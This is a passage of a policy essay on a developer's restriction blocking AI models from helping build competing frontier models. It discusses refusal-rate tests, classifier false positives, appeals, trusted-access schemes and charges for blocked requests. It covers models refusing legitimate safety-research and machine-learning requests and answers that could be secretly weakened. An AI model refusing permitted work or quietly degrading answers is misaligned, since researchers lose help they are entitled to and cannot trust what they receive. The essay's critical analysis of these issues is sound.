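Section 6.3.4 of the Fable 5 system card reports a test for one sign of this problem. Anthropic sent the models single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety purpose and measured how often they refused. Mythos 5 refused least often of any Claude model tested so far. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but less often than all the older models.

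This is good evidence that the models themselves will help with safety research, but weak evidence that the restriction does not affect that research. Real projects involve long conversations and many files, and their safety purpose may not be obvious from any one message. Anthropic also first published the card while the limit was hidden, and a test that counts refusals could count a secretly weakened answer as help. The changelog for the visible version does not mention repeating the test.

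### What the developer should provide

An honest restriction needs nine things. The table gives the reason for each requirement and compares the requirement with what Anthropic has published about the frontier limit as of December 2026.

| Requirement | Reason | Anthropic's frontier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the time | Users can discount or redo a weaker answer | Yes, in Claude's apps and the API |
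| Published scope and rationale | Users can plan their work, and critics can test the reasoning | Partly: a safety rationale and examples, but no full definition |
| Safety rules separate from competing-use clauses | A safety rule should not bar a careful company merely for competing | No: the programmers' documentation cites commercial terms |
| Appeal | A person can correct the classifier's mistakes | A feedback button, but no promise of a decision |
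| Trusted access on criteria a rival could meet | Careful developers and researchers can get the help | No published scheme |
| Reported error rates | Outsiders can judge the burden on innocent users | Only that the false positive rate is among the lowest |
| Outside audit | Users cannot check the scope or the error rates themselves | None announced for this restriction |
| Account of the developer's own use | Outsiders can see whether the developer also slows its own research | Partly: some figures on AI's share of research and on computing capacity |
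| Review date | Models and substitutes change within months | None published |

A developer can separate safety from competition by giving each its own rule and label. Anthropic's single "frontier_llm" label refers to "competing AI models", and a programmer who receives it cannot tell whether the concern is safety or competition. A company that received a safety label would know it needed to prove its safeguards, while one that received a commercial label could negotiate a licence or buy from someone else. If the developer also published how often it used each label, outsiders could see which concern accounted for most of the restrictions.

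A developer can publish the precise scope of its restriction without helping evaders much. For example, it could state that the rule covers training runs above a certain amount of computing power but keep secret how its classifier detects them. A university group could then see that it was outside the rule and use that in an appeal.

The developer should report more than its false positive rate, because a rate of 0.1% sounds excellent even when 92% of the flags are wrong. It should also report what share of its flags are right and how often it flags innocent requests about machine learning.

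A reviewer could estimate the share of correct flags by checking a random sample. With a sample of 400 flags and a true share of 8%, the estimate would usually be within about three percentage points. Barred requests that the classifier misses are much harder to find this way. In the example above, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one. An auditor could send test requests instead, and could also check whether the developer had labelled doubtful cases in its own favour. The signed records from the previous section would help the auditor confirm which model had answered.

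An update to Anthropic's biology filter shows what a review can achieve. Released two months after Fable 5, it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If a review cut the 1,000 wrong flags in the example by the same proportion and the classifier still caught 90 barred requests, about 38% of flags would be right, up from 8%. Most flags would still be wrong, so one review would not be enough.

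### Access for people the developer can check

Anthropic already runs an access scheme for another dangerous subject, cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Verification Program* loosens safeguards for approved users at three levels.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, and each may enrol up to 75 people. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand currently makes reviews slower. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic limits it to 25 people per organisation, reviews each application with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes.

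A scheme for AI research could copy several features of the programme. Anthropic publishes what applicants must show, and small testing firms without the usual accreditations can offer other evidence, such as certified staff and a redacted report. Applicants who qualify for a lower level get it while they wait for a higher one, and those who fail can reapply after seven days. Some work stays off limits to everyone. In a September letter to a member, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the member's status.

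The same letter describes a form that members can use to report suspected false positives, after which Anthropic's team reviews the specific block. For the frontier limit, users have only the general "Send feedback" button, which Anthropic says helps it improve the safeguards. A researcher with a deadline needs a decision on the blocked request, preferably within days and from someone who can lift the block.

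Schemes for biology take a similar approach. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Requiring an existing contract makes applicants easier to check but shuts out independent researchers. OpenAI also has a scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber.

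Lambert proposes an access programme for academics and non-profit researchers. He thinks the only valid argument against it is a wish to control frontier AI, which he treats as a matter of knowing one's customers. Anthropic already checks this group for a team subscription plan with 10,000 initial places, verifying that applicants are principal investigators, or the equivalent, at academic or non-profit institutions. It also plans to offer credits to researchers in more scientific fields, including for work that needs a lot of computing power.

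Checking that someone is a professor does not show what they are building or whether a company will receive the results. A scheme for AI research could ask applicants to describe their project briefly and state how much computing power they have. It could also bar members from doing restricted work for outside clients without separate approval. The cyber programme already has a similar rule. These checks would probably be enough for most university groups, because they lack the chips to train a frontier model.

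The test for rival developers would need to be harder but still passable. It could require an independent security certificate, a published safety policy, outside testing before major releases and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Red Team applicants can already use certificates from outside auditors, so a rival might not have to show Anthropic all its security arrangements. Anthropic could check whether the criteria were realistic by applying them to itself. A rule that biology filters must never lapse would have excluded Anthropic, which ran 133 million contractor chats without them.

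Anthropic also should not be the only judge of its competitors. The government's role in Specialized Access is a precedent for involving an outside party, although a government may also favour some companies. An independent laboratory could inspect a competitor and give Anthropic only the result.

Two terms of the cyber programme would worry a rival. First, Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, so a rival would have to leave its training code with a competitor. Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep such data in cloud storage they control. Second, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Windsurf had less than five days' notice when it lost most of its supply. A rival would need longer notice,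 written reasons and an outside appeal, except in emergencies.

### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic charges for blocked requests to deter large-scale evasion, but only in categories with "low volumes of false positives", including frontier development. Customers who use a fallback normally receive a credit so that they don't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse. The credit does not refund the blocked request, which also counts towards their usage limits.

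A low false positive rate is a poor justification for charging for every flagged request. If each flagged request in the earlier example cost $1, customers with innocent requests would pay about $1,000 in total, and those with barred requests would pay $90. Anthropic's error rate may be much lower than the 0.1% assumed in that example, but the company has not published it.

The charge also rises with the length of a request, which can penalise the wrong people. A researcher whose request containing 100,000 tokens of code is blocked by mistake pays as much as an evader who sends 100 probes of 1,000 tokens each. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, even 100,000 such probes would cost $1,000, a negligible sum for a company building a frontier model.

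Anthropic could refund a customer whenever a review found that the flag was wrong. It could also stop charging for the first 20 blocked requests on an account each day. Most researchers would then pay nothing for blocked requests, while someone sending thousands of probes from one account would pay for nearly all of them. Evaders could spread their probes over many accounts, so Anthropic would still need to look for coordinated groups. The present charge also does little to deter a well-funded evader, however many accounts it uses.

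### People an honest restriction would still hurt

A restriction that met all nine requirements would still hurt some people. Small groups would spend time on forms that a large company can give to its lawyers. Even a quick review interrupts an experiment, and a student with an unusual idea may not be able to describe the project well enough to get approval. Researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude would have no access.

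An independent researcher who wants to use Fable to study weaknesses in Claude might need Anthropic's permission, and could lose access after publishing an embarrassing result. Even if Anthropic never punished anyone, researchers who depended on its approval might choose topics less likely to embarrass the company. An outside body that handled applications and appeals would reduce this pressure.

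Developers of open models have the most to lose. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users, repair a broken safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that releases its weights gives up that control, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If trusted access requires safeguards as strong as Anthropic's, an open developer may be unable to qualify, however carefully it tests its model before release.

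A developer could relax the condition for open models below a certain capability level, where the loss of control matters less. Above that level, it would have to choose between refusing all open developers and helping to build models that nobody can withdraw. Lambert and others who consider open models safer would object to such a refusal even if Anthropic explained it fully and gained nothing from it.
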